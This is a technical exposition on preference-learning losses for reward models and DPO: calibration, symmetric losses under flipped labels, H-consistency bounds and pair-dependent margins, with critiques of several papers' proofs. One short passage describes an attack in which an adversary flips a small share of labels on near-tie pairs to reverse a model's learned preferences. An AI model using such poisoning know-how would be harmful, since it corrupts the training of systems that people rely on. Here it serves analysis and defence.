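
The order can be right even when the curl is nonzero. Suppose preferences follow Thurstone's model, which uses the normal distribution function where the Bradley-Terry model uses $\sigma$, and the true scores are 2, 1 and 0. The better response is then preferred 84% of the time when the scores differ by 1 and 98% of the time when they differ by 2, which gives a curl of $-0.42$. The Borda order is still correct because a better response has a better chance against every opponent, so the logistic loss finds the right order if pairs are drawn independently. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, has a curl of 2.54, not much larger than in the example with 60%, 60% and 90%. But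 no scores can match all three majorities in the cycle, whereas scores of 2, 1 and 0 match them in the other example. The triangle-curl measures how badly the log-odds fit a score model. To find out whether the order is wrong, we have to compare the majorities with the Borda order.

Wills and colleagues note that the same test works on the best pair predictions of any preference-learning objective, and that a curl of zero means a common minimiser exists. For strengths 3, 2 and 1, the curl is 0 for the logistic loss, 0.03 for the squared loss, 0.15 for SimPO's loss with $\gamma = 1$ and 1 for the hinge loss.

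Developers can't yet estimate the triangle-curl of a preference data set, and Wills and colleagues leave an estimator for future work. The estimator would need reliable preference probabilities for all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt. A data set with one pair of responses per prompt and one label per pair can't provide these probabilities.

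## Wrong labels and symmetric losses

So far, the preference probability $\eta$ has covered every choice that annotators make, including mistakes such as misreading a response or clicking on the first one out of habit. If the developer wants the order that annotators would give without such mistakes, a loss that is calibrated for the recorded labels may still lead to the wrong order.

### Random flips

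Suppose that each label flips with probability $e$, below one half, independently of the responses and of the other labels. The recorded preference probability is then

$$\tilde\eta = (1-e)\,\eta + e\,(1-\eta) = (1-2e)\,\eta + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2\tilde\eta - 1 = (1-2e)(2\eta-1).$$

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a 70–30 split becomes 62–38. The majority stays the same, but its lead shrinks from 40 points to 24. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* that every classification-calibrated loss therefore withstands random flips if the predictor can be any function of the input.

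The guarantee does get weaker. A wrong sign costs $|2\eta-1|$ on clean labels, which is the cost on recorded labels divided by $1-2e$. If $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}_{\mathrm{log}}$ is the excess logistic risk on the recorded labels, the square-root bound becomes

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\,\tilde{\mathcal{E}}_{\mathrm{log}}(f)}}{1-2e}.$$

At a flip rate of 40% the denominator is 0.2, so the same guarantee requires an excess 25 times smaller. We also can't infer $e$ from the recorded share for a pair, because a 62–38 split may come from a true 70–30 split with 20% flips or from a true 62–38 split with none.

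Score models have a further problem, because Bradley-Terry preferences with flipped labels generally no longer follow the Bradley-Terry model. Take three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and a flip rate of $e = 20\%$. The recorded log-odds are 0.57 for each pair of neighbours and 0.99 for the top response against the bottom one, but under a Bradley-Terry model the last figure would be the sum of the other two, 1.14. However large the difference in rewards, the recorded probability can't exceed $1-e$, so the log-odds can't exceed 1.39 here.

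If both responses in each comparison are independent draws from one distribution, the logistic loss still ranks them correctly. Flipping labels applies the same linear formula to every average win probability, so the Borda order doesn't change. With other ways of choosing pairs, flips can change the ranking. In the earlier chain of comparisons, with rewards of 2.1 for A, 2 for B, 1 for D and 0 for C, the logistic loss recovered the rewards exactly. If annotators compare only the three pairs in the chain and 5% of the labels flip, the best scores relative to C are 1.75 for A and 1.77 for B, which reverses the order of A and B.

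Flipped labels don't change the ranking that the squared loss produces. Its risk is $\mathbb{E}[f^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[Af] + 1$, and flips only multiply the middle term by $1-2e$. If the class of predictors contains all multiples of its members, as the class of unrestricted score differences does, the best predictor on noisy labels is $1-2e$ times the best one on clean labels. For IPO, flips therefore have the same effect as dividing the penalty $\tau$ by $1-2e$. Preserving the ranking doesn't help in the chain example, where the squared loss puts B first even on clean labels.

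Wrong labels can do much more harm when the model class is smaller. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a theorem by Long and Servedio about linear predictors and a broad family of convex losses that includes the logistic loss. For any loss in the family, there are data that a linear predictor can classify perfectly, but if some labels are flipped, training a linear predictor with that loss does no better than guessing.

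### Losses whose risk order survives

A loss is symmetric if $\ell(t) + \ell(-t)$ is a constant $K$. Three examples are the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-t)$, the ramp loss $\min\{1, \max\{0, \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 t\}\}$ and the unhinged loss $1-t$, which is the hinge loss without its flat part. For a symmetric loss, a label that flips with probability $e$ has an expected loss of

$$(1-e)\,\ell(t) + e\,\ell(-t) = (1-2e)\,\ell(t) + eK.$$

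Averaged over the data, the noisy risk equals the clean risk times $1-2e$, plus a constant. So if one predictor has a lower risk than another on clean labels, it also has a lower risk on noisy ones. This holds within any model class, including score differences, and the developer doesn't need to know $e$. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that only symmetric losses have this property if it must also hold for randomised predictors.

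Nishimori and colleagues use such losses for preference data. Their method, symmetric preference optimisation (SymPO), replaces the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric one. With the sigmoid loss, SymPO minimises the average of $\sigma(-\beta\rho(y_w,y_l))$.

They also allow for lopsided errors. Let $\pi_p$ be the share of comparisons in which the annotator really prefers the first response, $\varepsilon_p$ the flip rate for these, and $\varepsilon_n$ the flip rate for the rest. Their lemma states that, for any predictor that changes sign when the responses swap places, the risk is the same as under symmetric noise at the rate

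$$\pi_p\,\varepsilon_p + (1-\pi_p)\,\varepsilon_n.$$

In the paper's example, the first response wins 80% of the time. Only labels favouring the second response flip, and half of those do, so the equivalent flip rate is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. The proof randomly swaps the two responses, along with the label, which leaves every loss unchanged. After this swap, both kinds of label have this flip rate on average.

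However, equal averages don't make the noise symmetric on each pair. Suppose that an older model's response always comes first, and that annotators prefer it 60% of the time. If 40% of the labels in its favour flip and no others do, its recorded share falls to 36%, so most labels now favour the other response. Symmetric noise at the lemma's rate of 24% would have left its share at 55%. No loss can undo this, and neither can shuffling the responses afterwards, because the errors depend on which model wrote the responses, not on their position.

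The lemma holds if the annotation tool shows each pair in random order and errors depend only on position, because the two flip rates then average out on every pair. But the lemma doesn't cover bias towards a source, as in Nishimori and colleagues' motivating example of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality.

### Testing the rank-preservation theorem

Robustness to flipped labels is useful only if the loss ranks the responses correctly on clean labels. For strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the hinge loss fails to do this, which contradicts Nishimori and colleagues' claim that every classification-calibrated loss leads to a rank-preserving reward. Their theorem assumes only that the majority prefers the response with the higher true reward and that every pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data. The example meets both conditions.

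The error is in the step of the proof that cites a theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. The theorem states that if a predictor's surrogate risk approaches the minimum, its error rate approaches the lowest possible. That minimum is over all functions of the input, which here is the pair, but Nishimori and colleagues take it over score differences only. For the hinge loss in this example, the lowest average risk is 0.66 for a pair predictor, and scores cannot get below 0.72, so they cannot meet the theorem's condition.

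The theorem becomes correct if one also assumes that scores can reach or approach the surrogate's Bayes risk, which symmetry alone doesn't ensure. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, construct a symmetric, classification-calibrated loss that is 0 at a margin of 1, 1 at a margin of $-1$, and one half everywhere else. In preference terms, their counterexample has annotators who unanimously rank A above B and B above C, and who compare A with C twice as often as either other pair. Scoring B and C equally and A one unit higher gives a risk of 0.125, while any scores in the right order have a risk of at least 0.25.

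They also prove that a symmetric loss ranks correctly in bipartite ranking if it never increases and has a negative slope at zero, which covers the sigmoid and ramp losses. For preferences, we can see why from the inner risk, which for a symmetric loss is

$$\eta\,\ell(t) + (1-\eta)\,\ell(-t) = (1-\eta)K + (2\eta-1)\,\ell(t).$$

When $\eta$ is above one half, this is lowest where $\ell$ is lowest. For the ramp loss, that means any lead of at least 1, and not exactly 1 as for the hinge loss, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 are enough for three responses. For the sigmoid loss, wider spacing brings every pair closer to its minimum without reaching it. So if the majority preferences are transitive, well-spread scores reach or approach the Bayes risk, and Steinwart's bounds apply to score models in full. A wrong sign costs at least $\tfrac12|2\eta-1|$ under either loss, and with flips at rate $e$ this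 gives

$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{2\,\tilde{\mathcal{E}}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f)}{1-2e}.$$

This argument doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model or a particular choice of pairs, as long as every pair appears. The sigmoid and ramp losses rank A first in the example with 60%, 60% and 90%, where the logistic loss ranked B first. This is consistent with the theorem of Duchi and colleagues, which rules out only convex losses. The argument also holds when the flip rate differs from pair to pair, as it would if annotators made more mistakes on similar responses. Each pair's term in the risk then has its own factor $1-2e$, but the same well-spread scores still minimise or nearly minimise all the terms at once. Nishimori and colleagues leave such noise to future work.

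### The unhinged loss and the price of symmetry

Nishimori and colleagues count the unhinged loss among those their theorem supports, but its risk has no minimum. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the risk can be driven towards minus infinity by increasing the scores. The developer therefore has to bound the scores, and the ranking then depends on the bound.

With the unhinged loss, the risk is linear in the scores, and each score is weighted in proportion to its response's wins minus its losses. For strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and equally frequent pairs, these net wins are 0.70 for A, 0.13 for B and $-0.83$ for C. If every score must lie between $-1$ and 1, A and B both get 1 and C gets $-1$, so A and B tie again. If the sum of the squared scores is bounded instead, the best scores are proportional to the net wins and the order is right.

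A convex symmetric loss must be a straight line, because symmetry makes $\ell(t)$ equal to $K - \ell(-t)$, which is concave when $\ell$ is convex. Only a straight line is both convex and concave. A nonnegative straight line is constant, so every useful symmetric loss is either unbounded below or not convex. Charoenphakdee and colleagues propose a compromise, the barrier hinge loss, which is convex, symmetric on an interval around zero and steep outside it. It works well in their experiments on classification and bipartite ranking, but for strengths of 3, 2 and 1 it ties A and B, as the hinge loss does.

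The sigmoid loss is not convex, and this affects training. If the model scores the recorded winner 5 below the loser, the gradient with respect to the score gap has size 0.99 under the logistic loss and 0.007 under the sigmoid loss. The small gradient helps when the label is wrong, but it also means that the model hardly learns from a correct label when its own ranking is wrong. Minimizing the sigmoid risk is harder still when majority preferences form a cycle. If we add independent Gumbel noise to two scores, the lower one overtakes the higher one with probability $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the gap between them. The sigmoid risk of any set of scores is therefore an average of error rates over random orders of the responses. It can't fall below the error rate of the best order, but scores that follow that order come arbitrarily close to it as the gaps between them grow. Finding the lowest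 sigmoid risk is thus as hard as finding the best order, which is NP-hard in general.

Symmetric losses also give no estimate of $\eta$, because the best prediction depends only on whether $\eta$ is above or below one half. Under the sigmoid loss, no finite score difference is optimal even when annotators split 51–49, so the size of the difference reflects when training stopped, not how strongly annotators prefer the response.

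### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can keep the logistic loss and recover $\eta$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace DPO's loss $L(t) = \log(1+\exp(-t))$ by

$$\hat L(t) = \frac{(1-e)\,L(t) - e\,L(-t)}{1-2e}.$$

Its average over the random flips equals the clean loss. They show that the error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$ when the policies are log-linear in fixed features and the reference model covers those features well. Training then needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comparisons to match clean data, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

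Since $L(t) - L(-t) = -t$, the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\hat L(t) = L(t) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,t,$$

which is the logistic loss plus a multiple of the unhinged loss, up to a constant. It therefore has no lower bound either. A large model that sees each pair once can reduce its average loss forever by widening the recorded winner's lead. Overestimating the flip rate is also dangerous. If the developer assumes 30%, the expected loss has no minimum on any pair whose recorded share exceeds 70%. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the learner knows the rate, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

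Chowdhury and colleagues compare their loss with two others. The first is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023 and which minimises $(1-e)L(t) + eL(-t)$. Its expected value is lowest where $\sigma(t) = (1-2e)\tilde\eta + e$, so it shrinks the preference towards 1/2 a second time, after the flips have already done so, instead of restoring it. The second is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded label, $-\log\big[(1-e)\sigma(t) + e\,\sigma(-t)\big]$. Its expected value is lowest where the bracket equals $\tilde\eta$, which is where $\sigma(t) = \eta$, so it recovers the true probability on each pair. It is also bounded, though not convex. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average over the flips differs from the clean loss, but it does not need to match the clean loss to recover that probability.

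### Experiments with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first tested reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. The true reward of an image is its digit, and labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They flipped labels at random in a set of 10,000 pairs, trained a small convolutional network on it, and measured how often the larger digit scored higher in 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

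| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

The ramp and sigmoid losses did best at every flip rate. The theory so far doesn't explain why the logistic loss did so much worse. The pairs were random, so with unlimited data the logistic loss would rank the digits correctly at any flip rate below one half. A likelier cause is that the network memorised wrong labels during its hundred passes through the data. Scores for the ramp and sigmoid losses also fell by more than 20 points as the flip rate rose from zero to 40%, although flips don't move the minimum of either loss.

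The result for the unhinged loss without flips fits the earlier analysis. The network clipped its scores to between $-20$ and 20, so the best scores are 20 for the digits 5 to 9 and $-20$ for the rest. These scores order 25 of the 45 pairs of different digits correctly and tie the other 20. Breaking the ties at random gives an accuracy of 78%.

For the language-model test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct on 20,000 comparisons from each of two data sets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's response to each of 1,024 test prompts was more helpful than a reference response. The baselines were DPO, conservative DPO (cDPO), robust DPO (rDPO) with the true flip rate, and the ROPO loss. The win rates are percentages averaged over ten seeds.

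| Data set and flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | SymPO, ramp | SymPO, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, no flips | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| HH, 20% | 81.8 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 83.6 | 85.1 | 84.4 |
| HH, 30% | 81.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| HH, 40% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, no flips | 60.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 61.2 | 63.3 |
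| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.3 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 57.0 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 62.8 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 60.7 |

At a flip rate of 40%, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that lead exists without any flips, so robustness to the added noise explains only part of it, though the original labels surely contain errors too. ROPO's loss is the logistic loss plus a sigmoid term with 14 times the weight, so its similar results are unsurprising. The ten seeds varied the sampling of responses, so the averages give little indication of how much a second training run would differ. All the flips in both experiments were symmetric, so the lemma on asymmetric errors remains untested.

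Robust DPO did no better than plain DPO here, although Chowdhury and colleagues had found a large benefit. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for conservative DPO and 0.82 for IPO. The implementations may differ, because in the appendix of Nishimori and colleagues the second term of robust DPO has the opposite sign, which turns the loss into a multiple of conservative DPO. The sign may be only a misprint, since the appendix also swaps the two weights in conservative DPO, and the experiments cannot have used that swapped version. Without flips, it would have trained the model towards the losing responses, but the reported win rate was 84.3%.

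### Using the model to find wrong labels

Newer methods try to identify the wrong labels during training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives full weight to every comparison whose label matches the model's ranking and less weight to the others. In fine-tuning with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, its win rate did not fall as the flip rate grew and was higher than that of DPO on clean labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the model's own score difference to estimate whether each label is most plausibly correct, flipped or a tie, and then reinforces, reverses or neutralises the pair.

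Both methods use the model being trained to identify wrong labels, as the sigmoid loss does implicitly. A model that starts out wrong may discard the labels that would correct it, so Luo and colleagues' consistency proof for a linear model assumes that the initial fit points in the right direction. Honest disagreement also causes a problem, because if annotators split 70–30 on a pair and make no errors, 30% of the labels still contradict a model that orders the pair correctly. Treating those labels as mistakes doesn't change the order, but it makes the preference look stronger than it is.

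*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) drops the assumption that flips are random and lets an attacker choose a limited number of labels to flip. Near-ties are then the easiest to reverse. To reverse the majority on a 55–45 pair, an attacker has to flip just over 5% of that pair's labels. If every pair splits 55–45, flipping 2% of the labels in the whole data set is enough to reverse almost 40% of the pairs, and a model trained with a symmetric loss would learn the reversed order.

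## Limited model classes and the case for margins

Steinwart's guarantees compare a trained model with the best of all measurable functions. A language model of fixed size can't compute every such function, and training only a few of its weights narrows the choice further. As with score differences, some excess surrogate risk may remain however long we train, which weakens the guarantee.

### Bounds for a given model class

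Zhong's *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) traces the subject back to Long and Servedio, who found in 2013 that a loss that fails the classical test can do much better in a limited model class than one that passes it. Zhang and Agarwal showed in 2020 that such a result can depend on the class used for training, since a loss that fails for linear models may succeed after training over a suitable larger class. These results concerned the limit of perfect training. In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced H-consistency bounds, which are inequalities that also apply to imperfectly trained models. H stands for the class of models, or "hypothesis set".

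Write $\mathcal{R}^*_L(\mathcal{H})$ for the lowest risk within the class. The excess risk then has two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_L(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_L = \underbrace{\mathcal{R}_L(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_L(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{R}^*_L(\mathcal{H}) - \mathcal{R}^*_L}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

Better training reduces only the estimation error. An H-consistency bound therefore relates the estimation errors of the two losses. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, give it the form

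$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{tar}}(\mathcal{H}) + \mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{tar}}(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{sur}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{sur}}(\mathcal{H}) + \mathcal{M}_{\mathrm{sur}}(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

for every $f$ in the class and every data distribution, with a nondecreasing concave function $\Gamma$. The extra terms are minimisability gaps:

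$$\mathcal{M}_L(\mathcal{H}) = \mathcal{R}^*_L(\mathcal{H}) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal{H}} \mathcal{C}_{L,x}(f(x))\Big].$$

The gap is the difference between the lowest expected loss a single model in the class can achieve and the expected loss we would get if we could pick the best model from the class separately at every input. It is never negative and never larger than the approximation error. If the class reaches the Bayes risk, the gap is zero and the bound implies classical consistency, as *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) points out.

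The minimisability gap can also be zero when the approximation error is large. Suppose that annotators are unanimous on every pair, and that a predictor can choose any output between $-1$ and 1 for each pair. The best such predictor always outputs 1 or $-1$ and ranks every pair correctly. Its logistic risk is 0.31, while an unrestricted predictor's risk could approach zero. The classical square-root bound only guarantees an error rate below 79%. The gap is zero because the same predictor is best on every pair, so an H-consistency bound gives the correct error rate of zero. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) attributes this advantage to the fact that the gap can be smaller than the approximation error for a surrogate, whereas the two are equal for the 0-1 loss.

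There is no such advantage for score differences. If scores are otherwise unrestricted, a score model can give any single pair any score difference, so the minimisability gap equals the entire excess risk of the best scores.

Mao and colleagues prove that for smooth convex losses with positive slope and curvature at zero (in their sign convention), $\Gamma$ grows like a square root, provided the class can output any number at each input. They suggest comparing these losses by their minimisability gaps, since the rate is the same for all of them. They also warn that the target's estimation error need not vanish when the surrogate's does. *Linear-Core Surrogates* states its linear bounds in the same form.

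### Pairs that every model scores almost equally

*Mind the Gap*, by Mohri and Zhong, applies this framework to reward models and DPO, and first proves a negative result. Here, the reach of a model class on a pair of responses is the largest lead that any model in the class can give to either response. The theorem assumes that the class has an arbitrarily small reach on some pairs, can still order any pair either way, and contains the model that scores all responses equally. Under these assumptions, if an H-consistency bound holds for all data distributions, with $\Gamma$ continuous at zero, then $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for every $t$, which makes the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 1.

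The proof needs just one pair. Suppose the reach is 0.01 and all annotators prefer the second response. The model that scores both responses equally has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. The excess is 0.005, but if ties count as choosing the first response, the equal-scoring model is always wrong. With a reach of 0.0001, the excess falls to 0.00005 and the error rate is still 1. So $\Gamma$ is at least 1 arbitrarily close to zero, and hence everywhere. The proof doesn't depend on the rule for ties, because a model that scores the wrong response slightly higher has almost the same loss.

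Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, had proved the theorem for ranking in general. Their examples are linear models and networks with one hidden layer, in both cases with bounded weights. If $W$ bounds how fast the score can change, two inputs at distance $d$ have scores that differ by at most $Wd$, so close inputs have a small reach. Their remedy is to let the model abstain, at a cost, on pairs closer than $d$. For the hinge loss, the bound on the remaining pairs is

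$$\Gamma(t) = \frac{t}{\min\{Wd,\,1\}},$$

which shows how the guarantee deteriorates. With $Wd = 0.1$, the same excess allows ten times as many errors as with $Wd = 1$.

They tested abstention on CIFAR-10 images with a deep network and the exponential loss. Without abstention, the model misordered 8.33% of pairs. With a distance threshold of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1 per abstention, the average loss was 8.25%, but this improvement was smaller than the spread between runs. The results at the other penalties imply that the model abstained on about 7% of pairs. It would have misordered roughly 11% of these, compared with 8% of the rest. Close pairs were therefore somewhat harder to order, but the error rate on them was far below what the theorem allows.

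### Uniform bounds and single distributions

The proof uses a new distribution for each value of the reach. On any one of these distributions, successful training still leads to the right order. If the reach is $\kappa$, every model with the wrong order has an excess logistic loss of at least

$$\log 2 - \log(1+e^{-\kappa}),$$

which is positive. Of the two questions that *Surrogate Loss Functions* separates, the theorem answers only the one about rates. As in density level detection, the loss is calibrated but not uniformly calibrated. Convergence can also fail on a fixed distribution, as it does when the hinge loss ties two responses of different quality. The cause there is the minimisability gap, which is zero throughout this proof.

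Mohri and Zhong claim in their abstract that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is stronger than the theorem, and it is false for the logistic loss, since a tied or misordered pair has a loss of at least 0.693. A model with an average loss of 0.07 therefore misorders at most about 10% of comparisons. In the proof, the excess loss goes to zero while the loss itself stays near 0.693.

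It is also doubtful whether the theorem covers language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that these models satisfy its condition because they compute continuous functions, but the condition requires a single limit on the lead that holds for every model in the class. If a class contains every multiple of its members, any model that separates a pair can be scaled up to make the lead arbitrarily large. A second difficulty is that there are only finitely many prompts and responses up to a given length. If the class can order each pair either way, its reach on each pair is positive. With finitely many pairs, the smallest reach is then positive too, which makes the theorem's assumptions contradict each other.

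Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO's loss is consistent if the data contain finitely many pairs, all with unanimous and compatible labels, and the model can order them all correctly and scale its logits without limit. Their proof scales up the logits until the preferred response in every pair has a large lead. The conclusion also follows without margins, because the error rate is at most the loss divided by 0.693.

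In practice a training run of fixed length limits the weights, and the theorem is then a warning about size. With a reach of 0.01, an excess of 0.005 on a pair says nothing about its order. How much this matters depends on how strong the preferences are. Two paraphrases have similar scores, but annotators rarely agree on which is better. Suppose that $|2\eta-1|$ never exceeds the reach, and that the class contains scaled-down versions of its models. A short calculation then shows that a wrong sign costs at least $\tfrac14(2\eta-1)^2$ in logistic loss, compared with the best that the class can do on that pair. With Jensen's inequality this restores a square-root bound,

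$$\Gamma(t) = 2\sqrt{t}.$$

The dangerous pairs look alike but differ in something important. For example, one medical answer may recommend 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg.

### Demanding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose to keep scores apart. They first consider classes in which every model separates every pair of responses by at least $\gamma$, and in which some model attains a lead of exactly $\gamma$ in either direction. A wrong sign is then a lead of at least $\gamma$ for the wrong response. For a convex, nonincreasing loss $\varphi$, this costs at least $|2\eta-1|\,(\varphi(-\gamma)-\varphi(\gamma))$ more than the best prediction in the class, which gives a linear bound. For DPO's loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ the difference is

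$$\log\frac{1+e^{\beta\gamma}}{1+e^{-\beta\gamma}} = \beta\gamma, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Gamma(t) = \frac{t}{\beta\gamma}.$$

With $\beta\gamma = 1$ and no minimisability gaps, an estimation error of 0.01 in the loss adds at most 0.01 to the error rate. The usual square-root bound would give 0.14.

Hardly any useful model belongs to such a class. If a continuous model changes its preference between two responses as the prompt varies continuously, it must pass through a tie, which no model in the class can have. Mohri and Zhong acknowledge that the bound covers only models with fixed preferences or discontinuous ones. The scores must also span a wide range, since a thousand responses to one prompt, with scores all at least $\gamma$ apart, need a range of at least $999\gamma$.

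They therefore move the margin into the loss and train on $\varphi(u-\gamma)$, as SimPO does with the logistic loss. A pair with $u \le 0$ has a shifted loss of at least $\varphi(-\gamma)$, so

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{tar}}(f) \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\varphi_\gamma}(f)}{\varphi(-\gamma)}, \qquad \varphi_\gamma(u) = \varphi(u-\gamma).$$

Subtracting the best achievable inner risks turns this into an H-consistency bound with the factor $1/\varphi(-\gamma)$ and a leftover term,

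$$\mathcal{A}_\gamma(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{C}^*_{\varphi_\gamma}(\mathcal{H})]}{\varphi(-\gamma)} - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{C}^*_{\mathrm{tar}}(\mathcal{H})].$$

The inequality is the old argument that the surrogate lies above the 0-1 loss, and the shift doesn't cure its weakness for noisy labels. For any convex loss and any $\eta \ge \tfrac12$,

$$\eta\,\varphi(t-\gamma) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-t-\gamma) \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\big[\varphi(t-\gamma)+\varphi(-t-\gamma)\big] \;\ge\; 2(1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\gamma).$$

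So the leftover term is at least the average of $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, which is the lowest possible error rate. For the hinge loss with unrestricted predictions, it equals this average, whatever the margin. If annotators split 70–30 on every pair, the bound on the error rate is still 60% after perfect training, although the model's actual error rate would then be 30%, the lowest possible. For the logistic loss, a margin of 1 lowers the bound only from 88% to 84%.

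For the hinge loss, the calibration function gives a better bound, with the same factor and no leftover term. The earlier result for a hinge that starts at another margin, applied here with margin $1+\gamma$, shows that the excess error rate is at most the excess risk divided by $1+\gamma$. The leftover term in Mohri and Zhong's bound therefore comes from their method of proof.

The shift doesn't avoid the negative theorem either, because that theorem holds for every continuous, nonincreasing loss, including $\varphi(u-\gamma)$. On a unanimous pair with a reach of 0.01, the leftover term for the logistic loss with $\gamma = 1$ is 0.994, so the new bound is nearly vacuous in the same case as the old one. Mohri and Zhong conclude that margins are necessary for consistency, but they prove only that a hard margin is sufficient for a uniform bound, and that a shifted loss has a bound whose leftover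 term may be large. They also point out that shifting the exponential loss only multiplies it by a constant, which changes nothing.

### A margin that depends on the pair

A uniform margin makes the model separate paraphrases as widely as a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong's structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) uses a margin proportional to a distance $d(y,y')$ between the responses, for instance one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Its loss is

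$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l) - \tau\,d(y_w,y_l)\big),$$

where $s_\pi$ is DPO's score and $\tau$ sets the scale.

Two earlier methods, ODPO and SimPO, already used target margins, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes both as one logistic loss with a target margin and different scores. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) derives a pair-dependent margin from a constrained version of RLHF. This margin is proportional to $1/\pi(y_w\mid x) + 1/\pi(y_l\mid x)$, with the reference model's probabilities used in place of the unknown optimal policy's. It is large when both responses are improbable, however similar they are, so for the same pair one derivation can give a large margin and the other a small one.

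Mohri and Zhong prove a bound for a version of their loss that divides each pair's term by $\log(1+e^{\tau d})$, but they train SA-DPO without this weight. The difference is considerable, because the weighted loss counts a pair with no margin three times as heavily as one with a margin of 2. The factor $1/\varphi(-\gamma)$ in the uniform bound is largest at $\gamma = 0$, where it is $1/\varphi(0)$, or 1.44 for the logistic loss. This contradicts their claim that the factor explodes if some pairs are very similar.

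On a single pair, SA-DPO is calibrated for any margin, for the same reason as SimPO. But when each response has one score, a margin that varies between pairs can reverse the order of responses. Suppose that annotators compare A and B only with a third response C, and that the true rewards are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. B is almost a paraphrase of C, so its margin is close to 0, while A is worded quite differently and has a margin of 1. The expected loss is lowest when A leads C by 1.65 and B leads C by about 1.5. SA-DPO in effect gives a response extra credit for differing from the one it beats, so the model ranks A above B, although annotators would prefer B 62% of the time. Plain DPO and a uniform margin of 1 both rank B above A.

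### The margin-capacity profile

If no model in the class can produce a lead above $K$, a margin larger than $K$ leaves some loss even on easy pairs. Mohri and Zhong measure this by the margin-capacity profile,

$$\rho(\gamma,K) = \frac{\varphi(K-\gamma)}{\varphi(-\gamma)},$$

the lowest loss that the model can reach on a unanimous pair, divided by the loss at a tie. For the hinge loss raised to the power $k$, it equals $\big(1-\tfrac{K}{1+\gamma}\big)^k$. They conclude that losses which grow faster for wrong answers give better guarantees to models of limited capacity, with the cubic hinge ahead of the squared hinge and the squared hinge ahead of DPO's logistic loss.

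The ranking of the losses depends on the labels being unanimous. The table gives the lowest normalised loss for $K = 2$ and $\gamma = 4$, first for pairs with unanimous labels, where it equals the profile, and then for pairs whose labels split 70–30. Each number is the best bound on the error rate that the loss can provide.

| Loss | Unanimous pairs | 70–30 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.60 | 0.84 |
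| Squared hinge | 0.36 | 0.84 |
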